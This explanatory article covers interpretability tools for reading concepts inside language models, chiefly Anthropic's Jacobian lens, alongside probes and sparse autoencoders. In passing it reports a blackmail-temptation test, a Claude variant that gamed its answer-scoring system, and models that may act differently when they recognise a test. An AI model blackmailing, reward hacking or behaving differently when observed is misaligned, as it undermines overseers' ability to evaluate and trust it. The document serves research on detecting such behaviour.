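# Reading and changing concepts inside a deployed language model, and what this shows about its reasoning

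## What researchers look at inside a deployed model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and output text. Researchers at Anthropic gave its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which it completed with "8". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the researchers read that word from the activity in the model's middle layers. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" there and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the model answered "6".

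Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe this experiment and many others in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), lists the words that the model's internal activity would make it more likely to produce, now or later, on average over many contexts. With the J-lens, as with related tools before and since, a researcher who finds "spider" inside the model learns something about the model's state but still has to work out how much it affected the answer.

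### From text to numbers and back

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, Sonnet 4.5 splits "crookedly" into pieces that include "ook" and "edly". At each token position, the model holds a long list of numbers, which it revises in stages called layers. An activation is that list at one layer and one position. Each layer computes an update from the current list and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

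Most of the model's computation happens in attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so "spins webs" can affect the model's internal representation at the word "is". MLP blocks, which consist of artificial neurons, operate on one position at a time.

At the first layer, as Gurnee and colleagues explain, the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the token at that position. By the last layer it contains what the model needs to choose the next token. A fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, turns that final activation into word scores. The matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in the final activation (after rescaling) by the matching number in the token's row, and adds up the products:

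score(token) = row(token) · final activation

A further function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. In the spider example, "8" comes out on top.

The last layer therefore has a built-in translation into words. Later layers use the numbers in the middle layers, but the model's design doesn't specify which words, if any, those numbers correspond to. Tools such as the J-lens are attempts to translate them.

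### Concepts as directions

An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers. Many interpretability researchers assume that concepts correspond to such directions. If so, an activation carries "spider" strongly when it lies far along the spider direction, which a researcher can measure with the same multiply-and-add operation that the unembedding uses. A researcher can also change a concept by adding some of its direction to the activation or subtracting some. The best evidence for concept directions is probably that these edits often change the output in the way you would expect from the concept's label, as with the ant's six legs.

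A large model presumably needs many more concepts than it has dimensions. But in d dimensions, at most d directions can all be perpendicular to one another, and a measurement of one concept is free of contributions from the others only if its direction is perpendicular to theirs. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are only roughly perpendicular, which causes some interference between concepts.

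*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how two neurons can represent five concepts. "Dog" is neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0, "apple" is A at 1 and B at 0.5, and the other concepts, including "heart", are other combinations. If "dog" and "heart" are active together, the result may look like "apple". Anthropic's researchers tried a more crowded case, a tiny model that had to store 400 features in 30 neurons.

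Interference matters less as the space grows. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. That is 0.18 for 30 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Suppose 25 other concepts are active in the larger space, all at equal strength, with overlaps of random sign. Their combined error in measuring one concept is about √25 × 0.01, or 0.05, which is small enough for the model to work. With 10,000 other concepts active, the error would be as large as the signal. The arrangement therefore works only if few concepts are active at any moment. These figures are only a rough guide, because trained directions are not random.

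Superposition also complicates the reading. The J-lens assigns a direction to every token, and the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a researcher can write the same activation as a sum of these directions in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues deal with this by allowing only a few words at a time, usually no more than 25, and no negative weights. They note that this gives a different set of words, typically with less repetition, than taking the highest scores. The word list therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of rule.

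Researchers have tended to avoid studying individual neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. An Alignment Forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes this from superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Neurons can have mixed meanings even without superposition, simply because the concept directions do not line up with the neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a spectrum in toy models, where the most common and important features each get their own neuron or dimension and rarer ones share. The paper also reports clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in full language models.

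Recent findings have weakened the case against studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, a popular method that learns its own set of directions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. The residual stream still has superposition, because each neuron adds along its own fixed direction and a typical model has far more neurons across all its layers than the stream has dimensions.

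### What "workspace" refers to

Press coverage of the July 2026 results used "workspace" loosely. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) described a small internal workspace, a "separate area" for planning, and something called J-Space, without distinguishing them. Martindale's *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (2026), on the technology site Tom's Hardware, put both reading thoughts and the existence of a global workspace in one headline. It helps to separate the structure in the model from the tool for reading it and the screen that displays the results.

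J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few J-lens word directions with non-negative weights. Gurnee and colleagues claim that its contents play much the same role in Claude as the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain, a store of limited capacity that broadcasts its contents to many processes. If they are right, this structure exists whether or not anyone is reading it. The word directions lie in the same residual stream that carries everything else, and together they may span all of it, so calling J-space a "separate area" is misleading. Only a limited number of these directions are strongly active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of an activation's variance. The claimed role is also confined to layers from about 38% to about 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. J-space is also distinct from the chain of thought, the reasoning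 that a model writes out as text before its answer.

The J-lens could be useful even if the comparison with the brain turned out to be wrong. It could also misread a structure that is real, and its inventors say that it captures the workspace only approximately and incompletely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a revised version, the "J++ lens", which discards noisy data when computing the translation and more reliably brings out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. A new lens can therefore produce a different word list for a model that hasn't changed.

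The researchers used an interactive viewer that displays a grid of token positions against layers, with the top-ranked word in each cell. Users can also "pin" words to follow their ranks. In one example, the prompt asks Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model counts to five, while the viewer shows "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". Such a display can give a stronger impression than it should, because every cell has a top-ranked word, even in the first third of the model, where the readouts are mostly noise. The pinned words are also only those that a person thought worth following.

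### What "deployed" adds

Much interpretability research has used small models, some built for the purpose. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. All three are production models, so the results bear on systems people use, unlike results from a model with 30 neurons.

The drawback is that a researcher can read or change an activation only by running the model with its weights, the numbers learned in training, and Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. Customers see only text, so in practice mostly the developer can look inside, and an outsider cannot repeat the spider experiment on Sonnet 4.5.

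Outsiders can try the method on other models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), published alongside the paper, announced open-source code and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the internals of models. The demonstration uses open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on one such model. This is good evidence that what the lens picks up is not peculiar to Claude, but much weaker evidence for any particular reading from Claude, because readers have to rely on Anthropic's account of those readings.

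Researchers mostly study deployed models in test conversations, not in conversations with customers. They wrote the spider prompt and invented the office emails in a well-known test that tempts a model to commit blackmail. Other transcripts come from audits that Anthropic carried out before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in an experiment, and no customer received the altered answer. Some of the models in the paper were never products, including one that had not yet been trained as an assistant and "model organisms", which are deliberately trained to have a known flaw. It is therefore unclear how far readings from staged cases apply to ordinary use, particularly if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

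Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in training and in deployment. The interpretability team has also investigated real incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. Part of the motive is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to how it reasons. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps.

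### From the Golden Gate Bridge to word lists

The attempt to read a production model goes back to May 2024, when Anthropic published *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. The company's researchers had previously applied a technique called dictionary learning to a toy model and found features for things like uppercase text and DNA sequences. They then extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's deployed models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Russian text and in an image. Features for Alcatraz Island, the 1906 earthquake and the film *Vertigo* were close to it.

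The researchers then amplified the bridge feature. Claude normally says it has no physical form when asked about it. With the feature amplified, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge, and it mentioned the bridge in answers to almost any question. Amplifying a different feature, which responds to scam emails, led the model to draft a scam email, which it would ordinarily refuse to do. Anthropic pointed out that its users cannot alter the model this way.

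These edits show that the features can affect what the model writes. They are weaker evidence of what the features do in an ordinary answer, because the researchers had set the features to artificially high values. Anthropic said the presence of a feature for sycophantic praise meant only that Claude could be sycophantic. Finding a full set of features would have taken more computation than training the model did, and the researchers still had to find the circuits the features were part of.

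In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe activations in sentences and another to rebuild the activations from the descriptions. Anthropic used these models in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. The J-lens followed two months later.

Researchers' aims have also changed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it could make measurable progress. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic a year later. A tool may therefore prove useful by helping an auditor find a fault, even if it doesn't fully explain the mechanism behind it.

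### Present, used, explanatory

When a tool indicates that a model contains a concept, researchers can ask whether the concept is really present, whether the model uses it, and whether it explains the model's answer.

A readout is evidence that a concept is present in the model, though the tool may be listing noise. Even an accurate readout can pick up information that the model contains but does not use for the task. Anthropic compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To show that the model uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept and see whether the output changes. Changing "spider" to "ant" changed the number of legs the model gave, so the concept helped determine the answer for that prompt.

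The swap does not fully explain the model's answer, because it does not show how the model got from webs to "spider" or what else contributed to the "8". This gap matters little for a question about legs. It is more serious when a model declines to commit blackmail in a test and auditors want to know whether it would also have declined if it had not recognised the test.

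## Turning internal activity into words with the Jacobian lens

A language model's unembedding matrix turns last-layer activations into word scores, but the model has no fixed translation into words for its middle layers. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) supplies one by estimating how a change to a middle-layer activation would affect the last layer, then using the unembedding matrix to turn that effect into word scores. The estimate is a Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of one list of numbers with respect to another.

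### From derivatives to a ranked list

Suppose a researcher slightly increases one number in the activation at layer l and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at position t. It can also alter the final activation at every later position, because attention heads carry information forward. A derivative measures how much one final number changes per unit of change in the original number, for very small changes. If each activation has d numbers, there are d × d such derivatives for every pair of positions.

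In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens matrix for layer l is the average of all these tables:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over all prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_l,t is the residual stream at layer l and position t, where the change happens, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at position t′, where the effect appears. The condition t′ ≥ t includes position t and every later position in the prompt. The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text that resembles the model's training data. This gives one d × d matrix per layer.

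To read an activation h from layer l, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

The product J_l h estimates what h would contribute to the final layer. The formula then applies the same rescaling (norm), unembedding (W_U) and softmax that the model applies to its own final activation. The formula therefore replaces all the layers after l with a single multiplication by J_l. Sorting the tokens by score gives the word list.

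The matrix product W_U J_l has one row for each token in the vocabulary. That row is the token's J-lens vector, its concept direction at layer l. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) specifies that the fixed, linear part of the normalisation can be included in the unembedding rows beforehand. A researcher interested in a single word can then compare an activation with that word's vector without ranking the whole vocabulary.

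Fitting the lens takes some computation, because for every prompt the program has to trace the effects on each of the d final numbers backwards through the model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that each reading afterwards requires one matrix product. The standard lens for Sonnet 4.5 departs slightly from the formula by stopping at the penultimate layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the lists.

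### A toy example

This example uses a model with two numbers per activation and three words in its vocabulary, and leaves out the normalisation. The activation is h = (1, 2). The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "web" and (−1, 0) for "cup". Applying these rows directly to h gives scores of 1 for "spider", 2 for "web" and −1 for "cup", so "web" ranks first.

Now suppose that the remaining layers, on average, swap the two numbers. J turns (1, 2) into (2, 1), and the scores become 2 for "spider", 1 for "web" and −2 for "cup". "Spider" now comes first, with about 72% after the softmax. The direct reading was wrong because the first number stands for "spider" at the end of the model but not at this layer. Here the second number does, so the J-lens vector for "spider" is (0, 1), and the one for "web" is (1, 0).

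### What averaging keeps

The effect of an activation on the output depends heavily on the prompt. A "spider" representation may push a model towards "8" when the question is about legs and towards "silk" when it is about webs. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to separate the model's general tendency to output "spider" from these prompt-specific effects. Across a thousand unrelated texts, the push towards "8" is rare, so averaging mostly removes it, while a push towards "spider" should recur.

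The toy model can show this too. Suppose the remaining layers swap the two numbers in both prompts, but also add three times the old second number to the new second number in the first prompt and subtract the same amount in the second. The layers then turn (1, 2) into (2, 7) in the first prompt, so "web" wins, and into (2, −5) in the second, so "spider" wins. The average of the two matrices is the plain swap, which the layers don't perform in either prompt.

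This is a real worry about the method. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it, and they plot this for four open models. They then work out which directions survive the averaging. The strength of a direction in the lens is the product of three quantities:

strength = average effect × consistency across token positions × consistency across contexts

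Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. A direction with an average effect of 4 and consistencies of 0.5 has a strength of 1, while one with half that effect but consistencies of 0.9 has a strength of 1.62. The lens therefore represents concepts like a document's topic, which stays the same from one token to the next, more strongly than concepts like word type, which changes constantly. In the open models, J-lens directions were indeed more consistent than random ones. The same theory implies that a concept whose effect reverses or shifts with the context will appear only weakly in the lens, even if it matters a great deal in the current prompt.

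The justification has a second gap, because derivatives describe small changes but the lens multiplies the entire activation by them. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence. If activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian would be exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of the model's average later output from its current activation. Ostrow and colleagues object that activations are notoriously non-Gaussian, with a few numbers far larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues accept that this introduces an error, and find that in the open model Qwen3-8B it grows with distance from the output.

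The exact way the lens is computed seems to matter little. Gurnee and colleagues got similar results when they counted only effects on the current position, counted only effects on later positions, held attention patterns fixed, or used medians instead of means. Yan and colleagues got a larger difference on Qwen3-8B by keeping only the 20% of position pairs with the strongest effects. This raised the average number of cells in the layer-by-position grid where a known intermediate concept reached the top ten from 18.7 to 22.1. When they kept only effects on the same position, the average was still 17.1. So although the definition covers everything the model might say later, much of what the lens picks up comes from nearby effects.

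How the lens should be fitted also depends on the kind of model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the lens to models that run the same layers repeatedly. The standard version, which targets the end of the last loop, did not give usable readouts. Changing the target and fitting several lenses instead of one solved the problem.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The J-lens is related to two older methods. One, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to a middle-layer activation. This is equivalent to setting J_l to the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. The logit lens ranked "web" first in the toy example. It works well near the end of a model, where few layers remain to change the activation, and worse in earlier layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites earlier research finding that it fails altogether on some models,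 including BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens has a matrix and a constant term for each layer, which researchers train so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This training favors readouts that show the answer early. On a prompt with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens already shows "red" at layer 38. (Layer numbers for Claude models are percentages of the way through the model.) The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

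Gurnee and colleagues traced the tuned lens's early advantage to its constant term. In the first third of the model, the lens's matrix is practically the identity, and nearly all its difference from the logit lens comes from that term. Since the term is the same whatever the model is reading, the improvement can't come from the input.

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer on the Hugging Face website, compared two untrained readings, the logit lens and the J-lens, on Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model that anyone can download. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the logit lens gave likely next words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

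### How often the lens finds a known concept

To compare the three tools, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires a particular intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. The sets cover multi-hop questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typing errors. They chose one token position per prompt and checked whether the expected word was among a tool's top k words at any layer. They repeated this for many values of k and combined the results into a score, which would be 1 for a tool that always ranked the expected word first.

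The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on multi-hop questions and associations, and by a large margin on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall, and on associations and poetry it found almost nothing. In those two sets the reading position comes just before a full stop or a line break, so predicting the next token reveals nothing useful.

The J-lens needs surprisingly little data. On Sonnet 4.5, averaging over 10 prompts was enough to beat both comparison methods, and averaging over all 1,000 improved the results only modestly. This suggests that the effects the lens captures are common across texts, which the argument for averaging depends on.

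These scores show that the lens can find a concept when researchers know what to look for. They are much less useful for judging an unexpected word, because the test doesn't penalize irrelevant words elsewhere in the list. The researchers also chose only intermediates with single-token names, which suits the J-lens. Outside evidence also favors the J-lens, but by a smaller margin. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared how well the J-lens and the logit lens found words that the model Minerva-7B suppressed. In the first 35% of the layers, the J-lens found 14 and the logit lens found 12. Between 61% and 94%, the J-lens found 25 and the logit lens found 21.

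The J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token. Through most of the network, its readout is further from the model's actual output than even the logit lens's. The tuned lens predicts best, as expected from its training. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens's poor result a strength, because a tool for finding intermediate steps should not skip to the final output. That is reasonable given the recovery tests, in which the tuned lens did worst. However, the percentages in a J-lens readout are not the probabilities that the model will say each word next. A word at 72% ranks high in the readout, but the model may have almost no chance of saying it next. The J-lens vectors also have larger effects on the output when researchers remove or swap them, which is better evidence for them than the word lists alone.

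### Defining the J-space

A ranking scores every word in the vocabulary, including thousands unrelated to the activation. To get a short list, the researchers reconstruct the activation as closely as possible by adding together at most k J-lens vectors, none with a negative weight. This reconstruction is the point in the J-space nearest to the activation, and the difference between the two is the remainder.

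The three words of the toy model have the J-lens vectors (0, 1) for "spider", (1, 0) for "web" and (0, −1) for "cup". If k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin, one pointing up, one right and one down. The activation (1, 2) lies on none of them. The nearest point in the J-space is (0, 2), or two units of "spider", which leaves a remainder of (1, 0).

Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its points, but (0, 2) and (1, 0) are both in the J-space and their sum is not. A subspace also contains the negative of every point, but the J-space contains (1, 0) and has no ray pointing left. With a larger k, the rays become wedges, or cones, one for each choice of k words. Banning negative amounts keeps the labels sensible, because otherwise two units of "spider" would be the same as minus two units of "cup".

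The toy model also shows why the breakdown into words is not unique. If three words are allowed, (1, 2) can be two units of "spider" plus one of "web", or three of "spider", one of "web" and one of "cup". A limit of two words rules out the second version. In a real model, with many overlapping vectors, limiting the number of words narrows the choice but doesn't always leave a single answer, and the program picks words greedily, adding whichever helps most at each step. On an arithmetic problem with the intermediate value 21, it also selected near misses such as "twent", 26 and 29. Gurnee and colleagues think this happens when a concept is still forming, and that the program selects the right word a few layers later.

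The researchers chose the usual limit of 25 words by adding J-lens vectors to the reconstruction until another one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at around 25 vectors. They describe the limit as somewhat arbitrary and use smaller values in some experiments.

### Reading the viewer

In the interactive viewer, a user can read through the layers at one position to follow how the model processes a single token, or across the positions at one layer to compare different tokens at the same stage. A second grid shows how high the pinned words rank in every cell. This is useful because a word can rank fifth for a long stretch without ever appearing in the main grid.

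In the "count to five and introspect deeply" example, words about introspection rank near the top across many layers. In the final few layers, the next number or punctuation mark replaces them, so someone reading only those layers would see ordinary counting.

A single striking cell is weak evidence. The researchers gave J-lens readouts to an automated auditor and told it to treat each list as a "bag of ideas", look for families of related words, and put more trust in an idea that appears across several layers or neighbouring tokens. This is also good advice for human readers.

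Pairs of prompts that differ in one detail are more informative, because nearly everything else stays constant. In one pair, a user mentions having taken Tylenol (a paracetamol painkiller) and reports that "all my pain is gone". The dose is a standard 1,000 mg in one version and a dangerous 8,000 mg overdose in the other. The researchers read layer 58 at the word "is", before the user has asked for anything, in both the finished assistant and its base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant.

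| Model | 1,000 mg | 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Finished assistant | safely, safe, maximum | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |
| Base model | pain, now, feels | pain, now, feels |

Only the dose differs between the columns, so it must somehow cause the change from "safe" to "dangerous". Comparing the rows suggests that training as an assistant made the safety assessment happen earlier, while the model is still reading. The researchers found the same pattern in ten prompts in which users innocently describe hazards, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. Both models had words like "danger" and "toxic" at the top of the list while answering, but usually only the finished assistant had them there during the user's message. The set is small, and the researchers picked the warning words themselves. They also read the activations in these examples without changing them, so how much the early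 "WARNING" contributed to the reply is unknown.

### Early, middle and late layers

Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band of Sonnet 4.5, from about layer 38 to about layer 92, the workspace layers. The early layers before this band are noisy, and in the few late layers after it, the lists turn into predictions of the next token.

Several measurements place the boundaries at roughly the same layers. At the first boundary, the scores start to concentrate on a few words instead of spreading out as random scores would, and the top word begins to stay the same across neighbouring tokens. The J-lens vectors, which lie close to a small number of directions in earlier layers, spread over most of the available space. At the second boundary, the share of positions where the top words include the model's next token rises sharply, and the top word again changes from token to token. The transitions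 are more gradual in some models, and the researchers note that looking at only 25 evenly spaced layers makes the transitions appear sharper than they are.

All of these measurements use the J-lens, so the lack of readable content in the early layers could be a fault of the tool. Yan and colleagues' findings make this more plausible. The average Jacobian approximates the rest of the network worst at the early layers, which are furthest from the output.

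There is some evidence that the first boundary is real. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input representations of two countries and followed the result through the layers, using a measurement that does not involve the lens. Activations in early layers reflected the blend in proportion, but from about layer 38 they lay close to one country or the other. So something changes in the model at that depth, though earlier layers could still hold content that the lens fails to read. The boundary at layer 92 is less principled, because the researchers drew it after looking at the statistics and have no definition that separates an intermediate concept from an upcoming word.

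### What a word list leaves out

The lens's most obvious limit is its vocabulary. It has one vector per token, so it can name only single-token concepts. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. "Blackmail" appears as "black". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains why this is hard to fix by combining tokens. "Black hole" and "black coffee" share their first token, and adding the vectors gives the same result for "black hole" and "hole black".

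The lens also doesn't show how the model relates the words in a list, or whether it relates them at all. A reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" will naturally infer that a spider has eight legs, but the same list could come from a prompt about eight spiders.

Gurnee and colleagues say that most readouts in the workspace layers are interpretable, but some are lists that make no sense, and they have not measured how many. The unintelligible ones may be noise from the averaging, concepts without single-token names, or real content that people fail to recognise. The published examples naturally come from the interpretable readouts, so they don't show how common the unintelligible ones are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, also lists the single-token vocabulary and the noisy early layers as limitations that need more work.

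### Phrases instead of tokens

Gurnee and colleagues built two extensions to get past the vocabulary limit. The template lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it would appear. The researchers run the model on these passages and average the activations at the last position. The word's vector is then

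t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for word w, μ is the average over all the words, and Σ describes how activations vary and vary together. Multiplying by the inverse plays down directions in which activations differ a lot whatever the word. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. If activations were Gaussian, this would approximate what the J-lens computes, by the same theorem that Yan and colleagues use.

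On 126 multi-hop prompts whose intermediate concepts had names one to four tokens long, the J-lens found single-token concepts well but did sharply worse as the names got longer. The template lens did about equally well at every length. For example, the template lens gave "photosynthesis" where the J-lens gave "phot".

The Jacobian lens has its own faults. It sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, like the tuned lens, probably because it too learns from the model's upcoming output and not from the effects of changing an activation. Even when the model's actual next word is on the lens's word list, it is among the lens's top ten in the final layer only 67% of the time. A few words show up on a large share of transcripts for no apparent reason, and the researchers deleted them. Someone also has to choose the words in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, which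 comes to millions for the full list.

The oracle lens removes that last requirement by training two more models. The first learns to turn any phrase into a template vector. The researchers then freeze it and train the second, the oracle, by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). The oracle takes an activation as input and proposes phrases, and its reward depends on how closely their template vectors, added together with positive weights, match the activation.

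The researchers tried this on Haiku 4.5 with lists of ten four-token phrases. On the overdose prompt, the phrases included "this dosage be toxic". On the emails that tempt the model into blackmail, they included "personal leverage over him", where the J-lens gave only "black". Such phrases come closer to specifying who might do what to whom. At most positions, however, they just continue the text, and the more revealing ones tend to appear at full stops, line breaks and similar markers.

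The oracle lens takes far more computation than the other two, and it may share the faults of the template vectors it relies on. A trained model writes its fluent phrases, so some of the wording may come from the oracle rather than the activation. Gurnee and colleagues think invention is less likely because the first model is frozen, which prevents the two models from developing a private code. On new transcripts, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variation in the rescaled activations.

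## Other ways to read concepts from a model

The J-lens turns an activation into single words and derives its directions from the model itself, without labelled examples. Other tools turn the same activations into anything from one number to several short paragraphs. Tools that can express more generally need more training and leave more room for fabricated details.

| Tool | Readout | What its training requires | Cost of a reading |
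|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one chosen concept | Examples labelled for that concept | One multiply-and-add |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | The few active features from a large fixed set | Many activations, no labels | A matrix product |
| Single neurons | How strongly each neuron fires | None | None beyond running the model |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | Questions about activations, with known answers | A short generated text |
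| Natural language autoencoder (NLA) | A description in four or five snippets | Many activations, plus sample descriptions to start from | About 500 generated tokens |

### Linear probes

A linear probe measures one concept that a researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher collects activations from texts that have some property and from texts that lack it, then looks for a direction that separates the two groups. A simple choice is the difference between the group averages:

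w = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation with the property and μ₀ is the average without it. The probe's score for a new activation h is w · h. Suppose past-tense sentences average (3, 1) and other sentences average (1, 1), so w is (2, 0). The past-tense average then scores 6 and the other average scores 2. A new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is closer to the past-tense average's score.

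Probes take so little compute that a developer could plausibly run one on every token. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used them to tell test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. But a probe can rely on any difference between the two groups of prompts it is trained on. If the test prompts were more formal, the probe might be detecting formality instead. Probes also find only the concepts that someone has thought to label.

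A probe and the J-lens can disagree even when both work correctly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which a model was shown a JavaScript function and told to imagine that the code was Python. The instruction typically raised the property's name (here "python") by several standard deviations in the J-lens readout but barely moved a probe for Python code, which responded strongly to real Python code. Conversely, a past-tense sentence raised the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. The results differ partly because the researchers had deliberately removed the J-space component from the probes. Even so, a word's absence from the J-lens readout is poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

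### Sparse autoencoder features

An SAE finds its own directions. It approximates each activation as a sum

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, the d's are learned directions and the f's are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any given activation. Training adjusts the directions to keep the approximation error small while using few features at a time. Nobody has to say beforehand what the features should mean. Afterwards, though, a person or a language model has to label each one, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

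An SAE can show many features that the J-lens cannot name, including a good deal of bookkeeping. Gurnee and colleagues passed SAE directions through the J-lens and measured how sharply the scores concentrated on a few words. For one feature, labelled "numeric constraints and ranges", which fired on phrases such as "strictly positive", the J-lens gave "limits", "limit" and the Spanish "lím". But most features, including one for the loop variable in a countdown loop and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation, gave diffuse lists of words unrelated to their apparent meaning. Among features that don't mostly predict the next token, the share with a sharp readout peaked at about 15%.

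The labels are probably the weakest part of the method. One feature fires on technical prose, so its top examples suggest the label "technical exposition", but the J-lens gives "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" for the same direction. When researchers suppressed this feature, the number of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50. That drop is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The J-lens label fits this result much better than "technical exposition", which gives no reason to expect it. However, the top examples show when the feature fires, while the J-lens shows what the feature makes the model more likely to say. Both labels could be partly right if the model checks for fabricated content most often in technical material.

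Features can also track surface cues. A feature that is more active during reasoning may be responding to words like "Wait" and "But", which are common in written reasoning, rather than to the reasoning itself.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, particularly prompts unlike those in the training data. The team then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept using them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 open models. Anthropic has also continued to work on SAEs, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey include a June 2026 report by Der, Kamath and Thompson on a variant called turn-averaged SAEs.

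The DeepMind result is strong evidence against using SAEs where labelled examples exist. It is less informative about finding concepts that nobody thought to label, which is the main reason to train an SAE, but there is a negative result for that use too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An SAE trained on generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that linked the odd behaviours, which was exploiting the scoring system. In earlier work on the same model, an SAE had helped auditors only when its training data included the documents that had taught the model about the biases.

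### Single neurons

Reading concepts from MLP neurons requires no extra training, because the model already computes their activations. In many current models a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so one neuron can push the residual stream in two opposite directions. Researchers call these directions the neuron's poles and describe them separately.

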